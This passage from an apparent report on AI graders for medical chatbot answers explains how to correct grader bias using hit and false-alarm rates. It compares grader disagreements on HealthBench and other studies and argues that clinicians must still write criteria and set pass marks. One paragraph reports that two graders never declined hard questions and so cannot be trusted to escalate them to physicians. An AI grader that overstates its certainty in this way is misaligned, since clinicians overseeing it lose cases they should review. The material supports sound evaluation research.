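If an AI grader scores every answer half a point too low, researchers can measure the gap on a sample that clinicians have also scored, then add it to the grader's scores. If they only want to compare two systems, they don't need this correction, because the error is the same for both.

For yes/no flags, they need the grader's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

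true share of faulty answers = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

If a grader with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 26% of a system's answers, the share that should have been flagged is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%. This calculation corrects the total but does not identify which flags were wrong.

A bias that varies with something known, such as the dimension or the type of criterion, needs a separate correction for each group. In *MeditronFO*, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0 on the full HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 59.9 with Gemma. On the consensus criteria alone, Gemma gave the lower score, 84.2 against GPT-4.1's 90.6, so the difference between graders "cannot be removed with one constant". A third grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave the same answers 69.3 on the full HealthBench.

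Researchers can't reliably correct for a grader's errors if those errors vary in a way that nobody has measured. Suppose that systems A and B both have faults in 20% of their answers, but the grader catches 90% of A's faults and only 45% of B's, which are mostly omissions. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the sound answers from each system, it flags 26% of A's answers and 17% of B's. Researchers who correct both figures using the 90% hit rate will estimate that 20% of A's answers and 9% of B's have faults, so B will look more than twice as safe.

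Correction also fails when H and F are almost equal. With the five-point scale on MedExpert, GPT-5 Mini flagged 93% of the incomplete answers and about 89% of the complete ones (the second figure is calculated from the published results). A change of 2 percentage points in the share of flagged answers would change the estimated share of incomplete answers by about 50 percentage points.

### Which tasks can a grader take over?

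The evidence best supports having AI graders apply explicit criteria written by clinicians. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, graders using the physicians' checklists for HealthBench had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93. The researchers excluded this result because the reference verdicts came from GPT-4.1 using the same checklists, so it shows that models apply a checklist much as other models do. With checklists that the models had written themselves for MedExpert, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51, so much seems to depend on who writes the checklist.

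Even with explicit criteria, researchers should check an AI grader separately on each type of judgement. In *MeditronFO*, clinicians compared pairs of answers, and Gemma agreed with them about which was clinically sounder almost as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.48 against 0.51). The gap was wider for which answer was safer (0.20 against 0.31).

Graders can also look for possible issues, as GPT-5 did in MDHJudgments, as long as a clinician confirms them. However, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never used the option to decline in the German study, even on the hardest questions, which the physicians declined most often. Researchers therefore can't rely on these graders to pass difficult answers on to a physician.

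Models can also help draft criteria. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 adapt HealthBench's criteria to Japanese medicine, and specialists adopted 81% of its proposals and rewrote only 4% of the criteria from scratch. But the model started from criteria that physicians had already written, and it had instructions not to change the points, so specialists still decided how much each criterion should count.

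Clinicians are still needed to notice omissions that no criterion covers. If the writers of the fever checklist had left out the criteria for the emergency warning and the baby's age, the grader could apply the remaining criteria perfectly and the answer would score 5 / 5 = 1.0.

Clinicians also need to set the pass mark. *No-Harm-Jury* calls an answer "critical" if the median score for any type of harm reaches 0.4. By that rule, 13.4% of one model's answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam were critical. But the graders' prompt described scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "acceptable", and no physician checked the results. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge both problems. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would match the prompt, but would not show whether competent physicians consider those answers safe enough to give to a patient.
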